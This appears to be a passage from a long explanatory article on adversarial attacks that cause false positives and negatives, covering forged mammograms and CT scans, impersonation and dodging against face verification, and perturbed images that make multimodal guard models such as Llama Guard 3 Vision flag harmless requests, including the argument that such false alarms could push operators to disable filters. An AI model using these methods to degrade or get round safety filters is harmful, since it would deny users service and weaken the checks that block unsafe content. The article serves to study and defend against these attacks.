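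Garcia and colleagues use the same kind of picture for a good purpose. They erase abnormalities from mammograms and add the results to a classifier's training set, labeled "healthy". That label is correct because the classifier has to learn what healthy tissue looks like, but the same picture in the patient's file would be a false negative.

Finlayson and colleagues instead used changes too small for people to notice to attack a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The model's accuracy fell from 94.9 percent to zero in a white-box attack and to 15.1 percent in a transfer attack. The X-rays still showed the same lungs, so a radiologist looking at them could see that the model was wrong.

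This protection works only if somebody looks at the image and the diagnosis is clear. An insurer's automatic check might not involve a radiologist. Finlayson and colleagues also point out that an attacker could choose borderline images, on which even specialists disagree.

Radiologists may also be unsure when to overrule a model that uses details they don't. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, blurred mammograms to different degrees and gave them to ten radiologists and several neural networks. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blurring made the networks less accurate but had no measurable effect on the radiologists. Much of the fine detail the networks used was outside the areas the radiologists found most suspicious. If a model reports cancer where a radiologist sees nothing, it could be responding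 to noise or to a real sign the radiologist has overlooked.

The same finding suggests that the diagnostic model in the Pittsburgh experiment may have reacted partly to fine textures left by the generators, and not only to visible tumours. Zhou and colleagues asked radiologists whether the images were real but not whether they showed cancer, so we don't know how many of the altered images a radiologist would have misdiagnosed.

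### Radiologists who diagnosed altered lung scans

Mirsky and colleagues had already tested this with lung cancer. They altered CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images, by cutting out a small cube, using a GAN to redraw its centre and pasting it back. They used two GANs, one trained on cancers and the other on healthy tissue. Three radiologists, with two to seven years of experience, and a lung cancer model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017 then diagnosed 80 scans. The radiologists did not know that the team had altered 60 of them.

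| | Found the inserted cancer | Missed the erased cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Three radiologists | 89 of 90 diagnoses | 81 of 90 diagnoses |
| Lung cancer model | 30 of 30 scans | 26 of 30 scans |

These counts come from the paper's detailed results. Its introduction claims that the model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan was altered, but the model still reported cancer in four of the 30 scans with erased tumours.

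The radiologists thought that about a third of the inserted cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them needed some follow-up. So the altered scans would have changed the patients' treatment.

The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60 percent of the scans with inserted cancers and 87 percent of those with erased ones. The warning seems to have helped more against false positives, perhaps because an inserted tumour gives a suspicious radiologist something to examine, while an erased one could have been anywhere in the lungs. However, there were only five scans of each kind.

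The study is now mainly of historical interest as a test of image generation, but it includes the diagnoses that the mammogram study lacks. It shows that altering a scan's content can mislead the person who would otherwise correct the model.

### Can radiologists spot altered mammograms?

Five breast radiologists took part in the reader study by Zhou and colleagues. Four had between seven and 14 years of experience in breast imaging, and the fifth had less than one. There were five sessions:

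1. The radiologists looked at 100 real mammograms, knowing that they were real, to get used to the reduced resolution.
2. They judged another 100 images without knowing that these were all real too.
3. They judged 436 images, about half of them altered.
4. They trained on 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between them.
5. They judged 440 new images, again about half of them altered.

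For each test image, they could answer "real", "not real" or "unsure". In the second session, they correctly accepted between 53 and 92 percent of the real mammograms, so some of them doubted many. The table shows the results for the higher-resolution images in sessions 3 and 5, before and after the training.

| Radiologist (experience) | Altered images identified, before | Altered images identified, after | Real images accepted, before | Real images accepted, after |
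|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14 years) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13 years) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12 years) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7 years) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1 year) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |
| Average | 46% | 49% | 83% | 78% |

The team conclude that the training helped the four more experienced radiologists with little or no downside, but only the third radiologist's results clearly support this. The second identified more of the altered images but also rejected about half of the real ones. The first and fourth identified almost the same share of altered images as before. The fifth identified fewer and rejected real images more often than altered ones. Average accuracy over all images was 64 percent both before and after the training.

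Before the training, the radiologists identified on average 46 percent of the images with inserted cancers and 43 percent of those with erased cancers. Afterwards, they identified 50 and 44 percent. Each test included fewer than 40 images with erased cancers, so these small differences don't show that either kind of forgery is easier to spot.

Zhou and colleagues argue that clinics could tolerate some false alarms about real images if radiologists caught more forgeries. Whether they could depends on how common forgeries are. After the training, the fourth radiologist, who was the most accurate, still rejected 5 percent of real images. If one mammogram in 1,000 were altered, this radiologist would reject about 50 real images for every altered one in the archive.

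Radiologists in a clinic are also looking for disease rather than forgeries. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study that tested 17 radiologists on real and AI-generated X-rays. When they didn't know the study's purpose, only 41 percent noticed that some of the images were AI-generated. Once they knew, they distinguished real images from generated ones with an average accuracy of 75 percent. More experienced radiologists did no better, and the Pittsburgh study found no clear link with experience either.

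The generated X-rays were new images rather than altered scans of real patients, so the two studies' detection rates aren't directly comparable. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92 percent accurate for both real and generated images.

### Newer editing tools

Image generation has improved since the Pittsburgh study. Garcia and colleagues used a diffusion model, which creates an image by gradually removing noise, to replace abnormal areas in mammograms with healthy-looking tissue. A radiologist with more than 35 years of experience rated 70 altered and 30 real images without knowing which were which. The altered images received slightly lower ratings, but the two sets overlapped considerably. In a second test with six radiologists, the alterations were more convincing when the abnormalities were smaller. This suggests that early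 cancers, which screening aims to find, could be among the easiest to erase.

Even without an attack, four current diagnostic models in the study found only 63.7 to 73.7 percent of abnormal mammograms when the false positive rate was set at 20 percent. Adding the altered images to their training raised these rates by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. The team did not test whether this also made the models easier or harder to attack.

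Other diffusion models insert abnormalities into healthy mammograms. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) describes one that does this while keeping features of a reference image, such as calcium deposits.

Attackers may not need to train their own generators, because some general-purpose image editors can now alter scans from a written instruction. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) used ten editing models, including Google's Nano-Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image, to make 30,000 images with inserted disease and 30,000 with disease removed. These were combined with 30,000 real images to train and test a forgery detector. The collection includes chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina, but no mammograms.

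Their detector first marks the suspicious area, then gives its reasons and verdict, so a doctor can check that area. The team report that it was 7.65 percent more accurate than strong existing detectors. They also tested it on forgeries from editing models not used in its training, which matters because an attacker can switch to a newer editor.

### Signing images at the scanner

A digital signature can reveal an alteration no matter how realistic it looks. The scanner computes a short code from the image file and signs it with a secret key. The radiologist's software later recomputes the code and checks the signature, which no longer matches if anyone has changed a pixel. This protects equally well against inserted and erased cancers.

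In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues noted that DICOM, the standard file format for medical scans, already supported signatures, but they had not seen any hospital imaging network use them. They also intercepted and altered scans inside a working hospital's network, which the hospital had allowed as a security test. A software supplier with more than 2,000 installations told them that its hospitals didn't encrypt scans within their networks because this was "not common practice". In 2026, RSNA was still recommending that scans be signed when they are captured, along with invisible watermarks. Like signatures, watermarks can reveal changes, but they add noise that might interfere with a diagnosis.

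A signature only shows that the image hasn't changed since the scanner signed it, so it cannot detect earlier interference. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of an ophthalmologist who sticks an adversarial patch on the lens of an eye camera, so that a diagnostic model finds disease in every patient. The camera would sign each image as genuine.

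## Impersonation and avoided matches in face verification

Face verification checks whether two photographs show the same person, such as one stored on a phone and a new one from its camera. Kilany and Mahfouz (2025) describe the process in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense strategies*. The software finds the face in each picture and moves the eyes, nose and mouth to standard positions. A neural network then converts each face into a vector (a list of numbers). The network is trained to produce similar vectors for photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones for different people.

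Most recent systems scale every vector to a length of 1 and measure similarity by the cosine of the angle θ between the two vectors u and v:

s(u, v) = u·v = cos θ.

The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The system reports a match (a positive) if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that it rejects. An impersonation attack causes a false match with a chosen person. A dodging attack, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation, causes a false non-match.

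The same network can also compare one face with many, for example to check passers-by against a police watchlist. This needs a much lower FMR. Assuming the comparisons are independent, if the FMR is one in a million and the list has 10,000 people, a passer-by who is not on the list has a chance of 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1 percent, of matching somebody. At an FMR of one in a thousand, almost every passer-by would match somebody.

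### What a match leads to

When face recognition controls a door, a false match lets an intruder in, and a false non-match keeps a legitimate user out. When it checks faces against a watchlist, a false non-match misses a wanted person, and a false match may lead the police to stop the wrong person. An intruder therefore wants to impersonate a legitimate user, while a wanted person wants to dodge a match. A licensing office that searches its records for people applying under a second name faces the same problem as the police, because the fraudster succeeds if the system finds no match.

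Some attackers also want false matches on a watchlist. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, suggest that someone could confuse the police by making surveillance systems in distant places report the same person at the same time. They also point out that people with no criminal purpose may dodge recognition to protect their privacy. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) argues that privacy tools should aim for dodging, partly because a tool that lets users choose whom the system mistakes them for is easier to abuse.

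### Why impersonation should be harder

An impersonator has to move their vector into the region around one particular person's vector. At a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, only about a millionth of other people's faces fall in that region. A dodger only has to move their vector out of the region around their own stored photograph's vector, in any direction.

How far a dodger's or an impersonator's vector has to turn depends on the threshold. Suppose two photographs of the same person have a cosine similarity of 0.7, which is an angle of 45.6 degrees, and photographs of two different people have a similarity of 0, which is an angle of 90 degrees. At a threshold of 0.5, the system accepts any angle below 60 degrees, so the dodger's vector has to turn by at least 14.4 degrees and the impersonator's by more than 30.

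| Threshold | Largest angle accepted | Shortest turn to dodge | Shortest turn to impersonate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 72.5° | 27.0° | 17.5° |
| 0.4 | 66.4° | 20.8° | 23.6° |
| 0.5 | 60.0° | 14.4° | 30.0° |
| 0.6 | 53.1° | 7.6° | 36.9° |

At a threshold of 0.3, impersonation requires a smaller change in angle than avoiding a match. The usual claim that impersonation is harder therefore depends on a fairly strict threshold, at least in this example. The angles also don't measure how much the image has to change, because the same change to an image can move the vector further in some networks than in others.

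A dodger probably has a further advantage over an impersonator in a transfer attack. If the substitute network and the real one arrange faces differently, a change computed on the substitute may move the face's vector in a slightly wrong direction on the real network. This may still take the vector away from that of the dodger's stored photograph, but an impersonator may miss the target.

### Printed glasses in 2016

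Sharif's team ran an early physical test of impersonation and dodging, using printed glasses frames. They had white-box access to two networks, one trained to recognise ten people and the other 143. Three of the researchers wore the frames in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera. Each network classified a face as the most likely of the people it was trained to recognise, rather than comparing pairs of photographs, so a dodge succeeded when the network classified the wearer as somebody else.

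| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | C | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The six dodging rates average 96 percent and the six impersonation rates 68 percent. The impersonation rates varied far more, which fits the idea that some targets are much further away than others. But each wearer tried only one target per network, so the test can't show how often a target can't be impersonated.

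The last column counts an impersonation only if the network gave the target a probability above 0.85 (for the ten-person network) or 0.90 (for the 143-person network). This lowered the average to 54 percent. The thresholds couldn't have lowered the dodging rates, because an answer below the threshold also fails to identify the wearer. With these thresholds, each network accepted only about 92 percent of genuine photographs. The larger network still accepted 0.4 percent of ordinary false matches, and removing them all would have cut the acceptance of genuine photographs to 41 percent.

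Sharif and colleagues note that an impersonation that works one time in six may be enough to get through a door that allows unlimited attempts. With a 16 percent chance on each independent attempt, an intruder has an 83 percent chance of getting in within ten tries. Someone trying to avoid a match, like someone hiding a traffic sign, has to succeed every time. With a 95 percent success rate, they would get past ten independent checks only 60 percent of the time.

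### Both attacks on the same networks

*Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (Li and Shao, 2025) reports a larger and more recent comparison. It used 3,000 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of pictures of public figures, and twelve networks in three groups of four. The tests were digital, with a perturbation budget of 8 steps out of 255. In the white-box tests, the baseline, an iterative gradient attack, succeeded 100 percent of the time at both impersonation and avoiding a match.

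Results for impersonation and avoided matches differed when the same attack had to transfer to another network in the group. The table shows averages of the paper's individual results.

| Networks in the group | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Different designs and training methods | 70.2% | 48.3% |
| Different designs, same training objective | 83.2% | 76.6% |
| Same design, different training objectives | 96.1% | 80.8% |

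Dodging succeeded more often than impersonation in 32 of the 36 transfers. In the other four, impersonation was ahead by at most 2.9 percentage points. The largest gap was in a transfer between two networks of the same design, where dodging succeeded 94.4 percent of the time and impersonation 56.5 percent.

With half the budget, however, impersonation sometimes succeeded more often than dodging. On ShuffleNet, images made against the MobileFace network succeeded at dodging 44.2 percent of the time and at impersonation 70.5 percent of the time. On ResNet50, the rates were 31.3 and 42.6 percent, although dodging had succeeded more often there at the full budget. Li and Shao also used the smaller budget to make images against three networks at once. Impersonation succeeded more often than dodging on all three, and on six other networks it averaged 61.8 percent, compared with 57.4 percent for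 dodging.

A lenient threshold could be responsible, since it gives the impersonator less distance to cover. The paper's experimental settings do not include the thresholds, so its figures can't confirm this. A lenient threshold alone also wouldn't explain why dodging does better with a larger budget. The results do show that dodging is usually easier to transfer, but that impersonation can be the easier attack when the changes are very small.

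Physical tests are less informative about the difference. Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, tested dodging and impersonation against four networks that recognise faces in near-infrared light, using only the identities and probabilities that the networks returned. Their attack succeeded 82.46 percent of the time on average in the physical tests, compared with 64.18 percent for an earlier method, but this average doesn't separate dodging from impersonation. An impersonation counted as a success if the target ranked first, however low the probability. As the glasses experiment showed, a threshold can reject many such successes.

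### Images that match two people

When a classifier chooses one person from a list, an attacker who is identified as someone else also avoids being identified as themselves. Verification compares each pair of faces separately, so an attacker can match someone else and still match themselves. For example, if two people's vectors are at right angles, a vector halfway between them is 45 degrees from each. Its cosine similarity to both is 0.71, so it matches both at a threshold of 0.5.

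Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* that many images altered to impersonate someone else still match the attacker. They set the thresholds at a false match rate of one in a thousand on LFW and changed pixel values by at most 10 steps out of 255. In digital transfer attacks on two networks, images from a standard impersonation attack matched the target 25.6 percent of the time on average, but avoided a match with the attacker only 2.2 percent of the time on one network and 18.2 percent on the other.

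These low dodging rates are consistent with the results in favour of dodging, because the attack wasn't designed to dodge. They don't matter to an intruder at a door, who only needs to match someone else, but a wanted person who impersonates someone else may still set off the alarm if the image also matches their own face. When the team designed an attack to do both, dodging rose to 5.4 and 32.5 percent, while impersonation stayed about the same at 26.3 percent.

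*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) reports a similar effect. Its impersonation attack raised the average similarity to the target from 18 to 48 percent on FaceNet, the network in Tang's face experiments. Similarity to the attacker's own face fell only from 75 to 69 percent, so the altered images still resembled the attacker more than the target. The altered images passed the threshold for a match with the target 27 percent of the time on FaceNet and 54 percent on ResNet50. But ResNet50 separated people poorly even without an attack. The average similarity between attacker and target was already 66 percent, so the attack needed a much smaller increase to produce a match.

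An image can match more than two people. If k people's vectors are all at right angles to one another, a single vector can have a similarity of 1/√k to each of them. One image can therefore match three people if the similarity must exceed 0.5, and eleven if it must exceed 0.3. Real faces aren't spread so evenly, and some researchers have looked for "MasterFaces", single images that match unusually many people.

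*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) tests such images against accounts that allow between 5 and 30 login attempts. At an FMR of one in 10,000, it reports success rates 2.03 to 8.17 times those of an impostor who makes no special effort. At one in 100,000, they were 1.75 to 9.50 times as high. An ordinary impostor with 30 independent attempts at the first FMR would succeed only 0.3 percent of the time, and multiplying that by 8.17 would give about 2.4 percent.

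### How a stricter threshold affects the two attacks

Raising the similarity threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier, so it keeps more intruders out of a building but lets more wanted people past a watchlist.

In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) tested how well a strict threshold protects against impersonation. They attacked Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that returns a confidence score from 0 to 100 for a pair of faces. The scores come from an unpublished formula and are not cosine similarities. Amazon sets the default threshold at 80 and recommends at least 99 for law enforcement. In this black-box test, the attacker could see the scores for 100 images per target before submitting a final image. The table shows how often the final image matched the target on LFW.

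| Rekognition threshold | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 21.13% | 99.90% |
| 90 | 9.27% | 99.83% |
| 99 | 0.33% | 92.80% |

The strict threshold stopped almost all of the earlier attack's images but few of the new ones. Some of the new images scored higher than a second genuine photograph of the target, so a threshold high enough to reject them would also reject the genuine photograph.

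The team also tested public networks at an FMR of one in a million. LFW has too few pairs to measure such a low rate, so they estimated the thresholds from another collection. For each estimate, they compared photographs of 4,096 people, one per person, with each other. Only about eight of the resulting 8.4 million or so pairs should score above the threshold. Averaging 1,000 estimates gave thresholds between 0.52 and 0.55. The black-box attack succeeded between 32.63 and 89.27 percent of the time on three networks, so networks held to the same FMR carried very different risks. An FMR measured on ordinary photographs doesn't limit how often a deliberate impersonation succeeds.

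The choice of network can matter more than the threshold. One network, designed to arrange its vectors differently than public networks do, reduced the attack's success rate to 0.13 percent at the same false match rate. The attacker used the same substitute network in this test, so a better-matched substitute might succeed more often. Hiding the confidence scores would also remove information the attack needs, although Kim and colleagues warn that insiders might still see them.

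All of these tests sent image files directly to the software. At a real door, the attacker would also have to get the image past the camera and any check for a live person. The new attack's faces didn't look much like their targets, so a guard comparing the two pictures might notice a false match that the software accepts. The study didn't test dodging, so it doesn't show how many more wanted people would escape a watchlist at a threshold of 99.

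## Harmless images flagged as unsafe by content filters

Many AI services let people upload a picture and ask for information about it or changes to it. Before passing the picture and the request (the prompt) to the main model, a company may use a separate model, called a guard model, to check them for content that its rules forbid. A multimodal guard model can process both pictures and text. The positive class is unsafe content, so a false positive blocks a harmless request and a false negative lets an unsafe one through.

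*Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard model made by Meta. The model receives a numbered list of forbidden categories, the conversation with its picture, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the main model's answer. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated. The 13 categories include violent crimes, hate and false information about elections. In Meta's own tests, the guard flagged 5.2 percent of harmless requests and 62.3 percent of unsafe ones. It did better on answers, flagging 1.6 percent of harmless ones and 91.6 percent of unsafe ones, partly because requests can be ambiguous. For example, if someone uploads a picture of several objects and asks how to buy "this", the right verdict depends on which object they mean.

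### False alarms without an attacker

How often guard models raise false alarms depends heavily on the test. In *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), the best guard flagged 42.5 percent of 428 harmless pairs of pictures and prompts, and Nemotron-Guard-3.5 flagged 78.3 percent. The picture or the prompt in these pairs may look unsafe on its own. *PGuard* (2026) reports that its guards blocked between 0.11 and 0.60 percent of requests on average in real harmless traffic with pictures.

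In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of unsafe requests with empty stand-ins, such as a blank picture or a silent recording. The guard models still raised many false alarms, which suggests that they sometimes respond to something other than unsafe content.

### Pictures that trigger a refusal whatever the user asks

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe a false positive attack on guard models in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, a paper for the KDD data mining conference. The attacker, who might be a rival company, slightly alters harmless photographs of pets, landscapes or everyday objects and posts them online. When other people download the pictures and upload them to a service that uses the targeted guard, the guard classifies them as unsafe and the service refuses the requests.

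The attacker doesn't know what people will ask about the pictures. If the guard G takes a picture I and a prompt T and returns a verdict and a category c, the attacker needs a perturbation δ such that

G(I + δ, T) = (unsafe, c) for every T in 𝒯,

where 𝒯 is the set of prompts that users might realistically write. The perturbation must also stay within the budget ε.

An attacker can write a list of sample prompts and adjust an image's pixels until the guard answers "unsafe" to all of them. *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) earlier used this method to make the main model refuse harmless requests. The perturbation may depend on how the guard combines the image with the sample prompts, and so fail when a user asks something else.

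Another approach targets the guard's vision encoder, which converts a picture into a vector, without using the prompts. The attacker alters the harmless picture until its vector is similar to that of a single unsafe picture. But the altered picture may then share only the unsafe picture's colours and textures, and not the features that the guard associates with unsafe content in general.

Shi and colleagues instead move the harmless picture's vector towards the region occupied by the vectors of many unsafe pictures. The unsafe pictures that are already closer get more weight, and lowering a setting called the temperature increases the difference. For example, if the cosine similarity is 0.6 to one unsafe picture and 0.5 to another, the first counts 2.7 times as much at a temperature of 0.1 but only 1.1 times as much at a temperature of 1. The team describe this as matching the distribution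 of unsafe pictures, although an altered picture can also score well by being close to only some of them. The method still uses sample prompts to check that the new vector changes the guard's verdict.

### Results on four guard models

The team took 100 harmless photographs from each of two collections, TextVQA and VQAv2, and had GPT-4o mini write ten simulated user requests for each photograph. For a picture of a small blue van, the requests included naming the shade of paint, removing the background and writing a story about the van's owner. The table compares attacks on Llama Guard 3 Vision, using TextVQA photographs and a budget of 16 steps out of 255.

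| Attack | Sample prompts used in the attack | Generic questions | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of prompts (MLLM-Refusal) | 96.5% | 62.1% | 68.7% |
| One unsafe picture (MF-ii-tt) | – | 46.6% | 59.2% |
| One unsafe picture (Chain of Attack) | – | 60.8% | 62.2% |
| Many unsafe pictures (new method) | 98.9% | 77.6% | 82.8% |

The success rate of the attack based on a list of prompts fell by 27.8 percentage points when simulated users wrote the requests, while the new method's fell by 16.1. The paper claims that list-based attacks "fail catastrophically" when the prompts vary, but that is too strong because the first attack still had a success rate of 68.7 percent. In their own tests on four main models, Shao and colleagues caused refusals 88 percent of the time on average with a list of 50 general questions, compared with 93 percent when the attacker knew the exact question. How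 well a list of prompts generalises therefore seems to depend on the list and the target model.

The new method's success rates with simulated users were fairly similar across the four guards:

| Guard model | TextVQA, 8 steps | TextVQA, 16 steps | VQAv2, 8 steps | VQAv2, 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78.4% | 82.8% | 80.5% | 84.3% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 77.5% | 79.2% | 74.0% | 78.7% |
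| Qwen-Guard | 80.6% | 85.9% | 78.4% | 83.2% |
| ShieldVLM | 70.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% | 77.2% |

The paper's headline range of 78 to 84 percent covers only Llama Guard 3 Vision. Across all four guards, the range is 70.4 to 85.9 percent and the average is 78.7 percent. Doubling the budget raised the average by only about four percentage points.

These rates don't show how many photographs met the formal goal of an "unsafe" verdict for every prompt. With 100 photographs, a rate of 82.8 percent is possible only if the team counted requests, ten per photograph. In that case, 172 of the 1,000 requests were not flagged as unsafe. Those failures must involve at least 18 photographs, so the share flagged for all ten requests could be anywhere from 0 to 82 percent.

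In a test without any prompt, Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged 75.0 percent of the altered TextVQA pictures and 78.0 percent of the altered VQAv2 ones, so the altered picture alone is usually enough to cause a false alarm. For the two attacks based on one unsafe picture, the guard flagged 50 to 57 percent.

The success rate with simulated users rose from 38 percent with one unsafe picture to 82 percent with 50 and 85 percent with 100. The two older attacks also use one unsafe picture, but they achieved 59.2 and 62.2 percent, so other differences between the methods, or the choice of that one picture, must matter too.

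The team could also choose which category of unsafe content the filter reported by using only unsafe pictures from that category. Llama Guard 3 Vision classified the harmless pictures as violent crimes 80.6 percent of the time when the team targeted that category, and as sex-related crimes 79.8 percent of the time when the team targeted that one.

The paper calls the changes imperceptible but reports no test of whether people notice them. Shao and colleagues treat changes within a budget of 8 steps as hard to notice, so the higher success rates at 16 steps may come from changes that some viewers would see.

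The clean pictures caused almost no false alarms, but the team had selected photographs that Llama Guard 3 Vision classified as safe and replaced any prompts that triggered an alarm, so the result is weak evidence of the guards' ordinary error rates. The team also didn't test newer guards such as Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron 3.5, both of which *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) includes in its comparisons.

### Earlier false alarm attacks on filters

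Shi and colleagues may be the first to cause false positives on harmless inputs in a separate multimodal guard, but their abstract's claim that this threat "remains unexplored" is too broad. Researchers had already forced false alarms in text filters, and Shao and colleagues had used altered pictures to make main models refuse.

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) is the closest precedent in text. Zhang, Xiong and Mao inserted short strings that were not obviously unsafe into the templates that a user's software adds to every request. Strings of about 30 characters made the text filter Llama Guard 3 block more than 97 percent of harmless requests, including maths and programming questions. Shi's team cite the paper only as an example of work on reducing false negatives, although its subtitle is "Exploiting False Positives for Denial-of-Service Attacks".

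The text attack requires access to the victim's software or a way to trick the victim into installing a bad template. The picture attack needs neither, but the attacker has to wait for people to choose the altered pictures.

Spam filters faced the same problem much earlier. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 experiment in which researchers added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84 to 67 percent in one test and from 94 to 84 percent in the other.

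In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues sent a filter spam containing whole dictionaries of ordinary words. After training on these messages, the filter associated the words with spam and flagged legitimate email that contained them. An attacker who controlled 1 percent of the training messages could make the filter useless. The team also showed that an attacker could block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. These attacks changed the filter during training, while Shi's attack alters only the guard's input.

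### Attacking a filter without access to its weights

Shi's attack is white-box, so it requires access to the filter's weights. This is realistic when a service uses an open guard model without modifying it, since anyone can download an exact copy, but not when the weights are secret.

Pictures made to trigger one of the four guards rarely triggered another. The success rates were between 0.7 and 3.7 percent, probably because the guards use different vision encoders. This would help a company that wanted to disrupt a competitor's service without triggering its own guard. But an attacker who doesn't know which guard a service uses would probably fail. The study provides no direct evidence that closed filters are vulnerable. It mentions OpenAI's moderation service as an example of a guard but doesn't test it.

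Keeping the weights secret may offer less protection than these figures suggest, because a closed filter might be a modified version of an open one. In Zhang's tests on text, strings made against Llama Guard 3 worked 65.8 percent of the time on its predecessor, Llama Guard 2, but only 0.7 percent of the time on GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues did not test whether images made against one version of a guard also work on another version.

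An attacker can also target several open models with one picture. In a test with only ten pairs of pictures and questions, Shao and colleagues designed each picture to make three models refuse, and the models did so 90, 80 and 80 percent of the time. A fourth, untargeted model never refused. The results suggest that an attacker may not need to know which open guard a service uses.

An attacker can try a black-box attack, as Zhang and colleagues did with text. Their strings caused Llama Guard 3 to block up to 86.6 percent of harmless requests, but caused GPT-4o to block at most 15.5 percent. Shi's team did not test a similar attack with images.

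### Defences and their side effects

Services often compress or resize pictures before checking them, which might remove a fine perturbation. Shi and colleagues tested three simple kinds of processing on TextVQA pictures altered by up to 8 steps. Without processing, the attack succeeded 78.4 percent of the time against Llama Guard 3 Vision. JPEG compression reduced this to 71.2 percent, blurring to 67.0 percent and smoothing to 61.4 percent. The attacker had not prepared for any of these defences. The paper doesn't report whether the defences made the guard miss more unsafe pictures.

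Defences can severely reduce performance on ordinary inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested two defences against their text attack, one that randomly changes the request and one that adds a protective prompt. Both reduced the attack's success rate, but on ordinary requests they lowered the guard's true positive rate to below 30 percent and raised its false positive rate above 10 percent. Shao and colleagues found that adding random noise to pictures made the main model refuse less often but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 92 to about 80 percent.

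A service could also let the main model answer first and then have the guard check the answer. Chi and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 Vision relies mainly on the text of the answer in this setting, so an altered picture might cause fewer false alarms. Shi's team tested only the check on incoming requests. However, the main model would have to process every unsafe request before the guard could block anything.

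### Who bears the cost

The immediate harm is that people can't use the service for ordinary tasks. Shi and colleagues call this a logical denial of service, because the attacker exploits the filter's rules instead of overloading the computers. An older term for it is an attack on availability.

Disrupting a whole service would require many people to use the altered pictures. Suppose a guard normally blocks 0.5 percent of harmless requests and an altered picture has an 80 percent chance of causing a block. False alarms would double if about 0.6 percent of harmless requests included an altered picture, which is about 6,300 requests a day for a service that receives a million. The paper doesn't estimate how far such pictures would spread. An attacker can do much more harm to a small group, for instance by altering the pictures that one club or company shares with its members.

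Users who followed the rules may also be sanctioned. If a service suspends anyone who has three requests blocked, someone who tries an altered picture five times, with an independent 80 percent chance of a block each time, has a 94 percent chance of being suspended. With an ordinary false alarm rate of 0.5 percent, the chance would be about one in 800,000. Requests about the same picture aren't really independent, but users naturally reword refused requests, which could look like persistent abuse. The accusation may also matter more than the refusal, as with forced matches in photo scanning, and this attacker can make the filter flag a holiday photograph as a sex-related crime.

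Repeated false alarms may also lead users to distrust the filter and operators to loosen it or switch it off. Shi and colleagues named their paper after the fable of the boy who cried wolf, but they didn't measure users' trust or test how operators would react. Nelson and colleagues had already argued that someone whose spam filter keeps hiding legitimate email will either disable it or search through the spam folder, and will see more spam either way.

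Attackers can make guard models miss unsafe content directly. If this argument is right, they can also get unsafe content through indirectly, by causing false positives that lead operators to disable the filter. Chi and colleagues overlooked this possibility when they wrote that making their guard misclassify safe conversations "does not seem to be a useful goal".

The effect of removing a guard depends on how many unsafe requests the main model refuses itself. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, sent models 100 harmful requests written inside pictures. Without a guard, 60 percent succeeded against Pixtral 12B but only 6 percent against Qwen3-VL 8B. A multimodal guard reduced these rates to 2 percent and zero. Switching to a guard that processes only text would avoid false alarms caused by altered pictures, but with two such guards in front of Pixtral, 59 and 61 percent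 of the harmful requests succeeded, about the same as with no guard.

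## Forced matches in Apple's NeuralHash photo scanning

In August 2021, Apple announced a system to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos people upload to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. A neural network on the phone, called NeuralHash, would turn each photo into a short code, and the system would compare it with a list of codes from known abuse images. Unlike a guard model, the system would not judge what a photo shows. A match with the list is a positive, so a false positive is a harmless photo whose code is on the list, and a false negative is a copy of a known abuse image that the system fails to match.

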